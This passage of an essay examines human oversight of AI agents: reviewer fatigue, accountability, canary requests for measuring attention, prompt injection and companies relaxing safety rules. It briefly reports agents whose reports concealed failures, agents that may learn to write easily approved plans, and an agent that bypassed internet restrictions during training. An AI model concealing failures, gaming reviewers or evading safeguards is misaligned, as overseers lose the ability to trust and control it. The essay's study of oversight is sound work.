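Amazon still relies on human approval. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that in March 2026 the company responded to a series of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. This partly fits Brandwine's view, because reviewing a finished change is a different job from approving each command. But senior engineers can also get tired of repeated approvals. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* notes that Amazon was cutting staff at the time and reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, which together would leave fewer people with more to review.

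### Who answers for the agent

IBM objects to putting a human in the loop for another reason. According to The Next Web, the company warned that the practice amounts to "liability laundering" and called for human accountability at every stage of AI development. On this view, a company can use a person's click to blame them for a bad system.

Passi and Singh (2026) share this concern in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person in this position takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions made likely. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents, where an agent could produce a plausible result by a wrong method. A reviewer who saw only the result might approve it and later be held responsible for it.

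Brandwine would hold the person who deployed the agent responsible. In CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026), he says that if his agent writes a script that causes an outage when it runs, "that's still my responsibility". This helps because whoever deploys an agent can often choose how much access it gets. If they have to answer for its damage, they have good reason to keep that access narrow, unlike the foreman who let a risky job go on.

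Naming someone as responsible for an AI system doesn't give them control over it. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives and found that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers among them had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. Of all the executives, 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than their IT departments could track. IBM sells AI to such companies, so it has an interest in the subject, but the complaint is believable. AIhub similarly objects that often no single person controls every step that leads to a harm, and that agents can act faster than anyone can intervene.

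In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot observes that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the records it needs. A company that rents an agent may depend on the vendor to find out what happened.

When reporters linked two outages in Amazon's cloud division to an AI coding tool, Amazon called the problem "user access control", meaning that people had set the permissions badly. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, accused the company of blaming its engineers to protect a product launch. Amazon's explanation could be correct, since a tool can delete only what its permissions allow. Engineers might still ask who had encouraged them to use the tool and who had chosen its default settings.

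Passi and Singh want organisations to specify, before anything goes wrong, who can halt an agent, withdraw its credentials, inspect its records or require it to repeat the work. They also want organisations to give those people time and training, and to buy a product only if the vendor provides access to its incident logs. These are sensible conditions for naming someone to oversee an agent, because a person who can't stop it or find out what it did can do little to prevent harm, even if they accept the blame afterwards.

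### Four remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that reviewers get worse but want to support them rather than give up on them. They argue that the more work an agent does, the less practice its reviewer gets at judging that work. They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim, which could weaken review further.

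The paper lists more than twenty remedies. Four of them concern how an organisation treats its reviewers:

- It can track review time. The warning signs are reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated.
- It can rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without.
- It can make reviewers regularly practise the underlying work without AI.
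- It can separate the reviewers from those who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

This is a position paper and does not test these four remedies. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of any of them on people who oversee AI agents, so we have to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

The nearest evidence on tracking comes from the hospital badges, which raised hand washing sharply until some units stopped using them. The badges recorded the use of soap or gel, which is close to what the hospitals wanted, but review time is a much poorer measure of attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to meet it. A reviewer who must spend at least a minute on each request can open it and then look at his phone. The paper also acknowledges that tracking is workplace surveillance, and that managers could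 later use the data to judge people's performance.

Rotating overseers may help with fatigue, since hospital staff washed their hands more often after longer breaks between shifts. The benefit may be limited, though, because most testers in Anthropic's test missed the dangerous command even when they were fresh.

The argument for practice without AI rests mostly on an analogy with pilots. The World Economic Forum notes that they must regularly fly without the autopilot. A programmer who still fixes bugs by hand will plausibly recognise a bad fix more easily. Half a day of practice every two weeks would take 5% of a programmer's working time, and we don't know how many more of an agent's mistakes it would help them catch.

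Separating the roles addresses an obvious conflict of interest, but it works only if the reviewer has independent information, which NASA's reviewers lacked. A code reviewer who reads only the agent's summary is in a similar position, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. Separation is also impractical for ordinary approval prompts, where the person answering is usually the one who wants the task finished.

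Some of the paper's other remedies add friction, for example by making reviewers record their own decisions before they see the AI's recommendation. The paper does cite experimental work on these remedies, including early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. If an organisation makes such a feature optional, its staff may therefore switch it off.

### Planting harmful requests

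An organisation can measure its reviewers' attention more directly by planting harmful requests among the ordinary ones. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted requests "canaries". The software must not carry out a canary, even if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose a company plants 20 harmful requests over a month and a reviewer stops 12. His detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, but he might have done better or worse with another 20. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 39% to 78%. The company has learned that he misses a good many harmful requests, but can't tell whether he usually stops four in ten or nearly eight in ten. More planted requests narrow the range:

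| Requests planted | Requests stopped | Detection rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

Even the first result helps the company decide what to leave to him. If his agents make ten truly harmful requests a year and he stops 60%, four will get through, or about two to six given the uncertainty. That might be acceptable for badly worded emails but not for deleting customer records, so the company should block that action by technical means or require more than one check.

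Twenty planted requests are too few to show whether one reviewer is getting worse. If he stops 12 of 20 in January and eight of 20 in June, the fall of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 30 points. The company would need nearly a hundred planted requests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. It could combine the results of several reviewers, which would show how the team was doing without singling anybody out.

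The company also has to count the ordinary requests that a reviewer refuses, because somebody who refuses everything will stop all 20 planted requests and make the agents useless. If a reviewer stops 12 of the 20 and refuses 50 of 1,000 ordinary requests, he is clearly telling them apart. If he refuses 600 of the 1,000, he is refusing both kinds at the same rate of 60%, which gives no evidence that he can tell them apart.

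The planted requests also have to resemble real dangers. Any reviewer who is paying attention can catch a command to wipe the whole disk, but catching a command to delete the wrong customer's folder requires understanding the task. A reviewer who reliably catches the first kind may still miss the second. And if reviewers learn to recognise the planted requests, perhaps because they all arrive on the first Monday of the month, the score will measure how well they spot tests rather than how well they spot dangerous requests.

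Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test request should be given a break, a different task or retraining. This is better than punishment, which would give reviewers a reason to warn one another about the tests and hide real mistakes. The managers who set the workload should also see the results, since a low score may mean there were too many requests for anyone to read in the time allowed.

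### Are AI companies normalizing deviance?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argues that the companies that make AI products relax too, as reviewers might. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, he says that these companies treat the output of language models as reliable although they know it is not, and let it trigger actions with serious consequences. Because nothing bad usually happens, they lower their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time".

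His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. He thinks companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 sessions without harm, but only 30 of them contain an attack. Only those 30 tested its defences, and by the rule of three, 30 failed attacks are still consistent with a success rate of about one in ten. Attackers also change their methods, so even a long record of failed attacks may not apply to the next one.

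Companies' explanations of their own failures can help show whether they have let known rules lapse. Amazon's briefing on its outages, as The Decoder quotes it, mentions new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". If that is accurate, the engineers had no settled rule to abandon. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* also mentions advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which sounds like an error.

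Two incidents during development and testing in 2026 are also poor examples of staff ceasing to apply a rule. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfiguration is an error unless somebody knew about it and carried on. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got past a filter on its internet access during training. In that case a technical barrier failed, and OpenAI stopped the training run.

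These explanations come from companies with an interest in how they look, and an error is less embarrassing than a violation. The explanations also don't refute Rehberger's charge, since a company can follow its own rules while accepting more and more risk, as NASA did. A better test would use the companies' records from each product release. Rehberger would have a strong case if a company accepted a higher rate of successful prompt injections each time, and its only new evidence was that customers had not yet come to harm. His case would be weaker if the company accepted more risk in one place because it had added a tested safeguard elsewhere.

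### Rules that companies openly rewrite

A company can also publicly drop a safety rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That version also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

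Semafor (2026) reported that Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development. Transformer (2026), a publication on AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone may simply let a less careful one overtake it. The obvious criticism is that the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop when its rivals are close, which is when a company feels the most pressure to cut corners.

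This change was public, unlike the electricians' quiet departure from the pairs rule. Anybody can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy and object to the change. People outside the company also know they can no longer rely on the earlier promise.

An open decision can still be a bad one, as NASA's formal approvals of the damaged seals were. It helps to ask what had changed when the company rewrote the rule. If it had learned that the danger was smaller or that another safeguard worked better, the revision may be sound. If the rule had only become harder to keep, the danger is as large as before. Anthropic seems to have changed its rule mostly because it had become harder to keep, so the change is a better example of Rasmussen's pressure towards the limit of safety than of people learning from safe outcomes.

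The same question applies when a company stops asking its staff to approve each of an agent's actions, even if it has good evidence that they no longer read the requests. That evidence is a reason to replace the approvals with a check that works, and the company should test the replacement with the same planted requests before relying on it.
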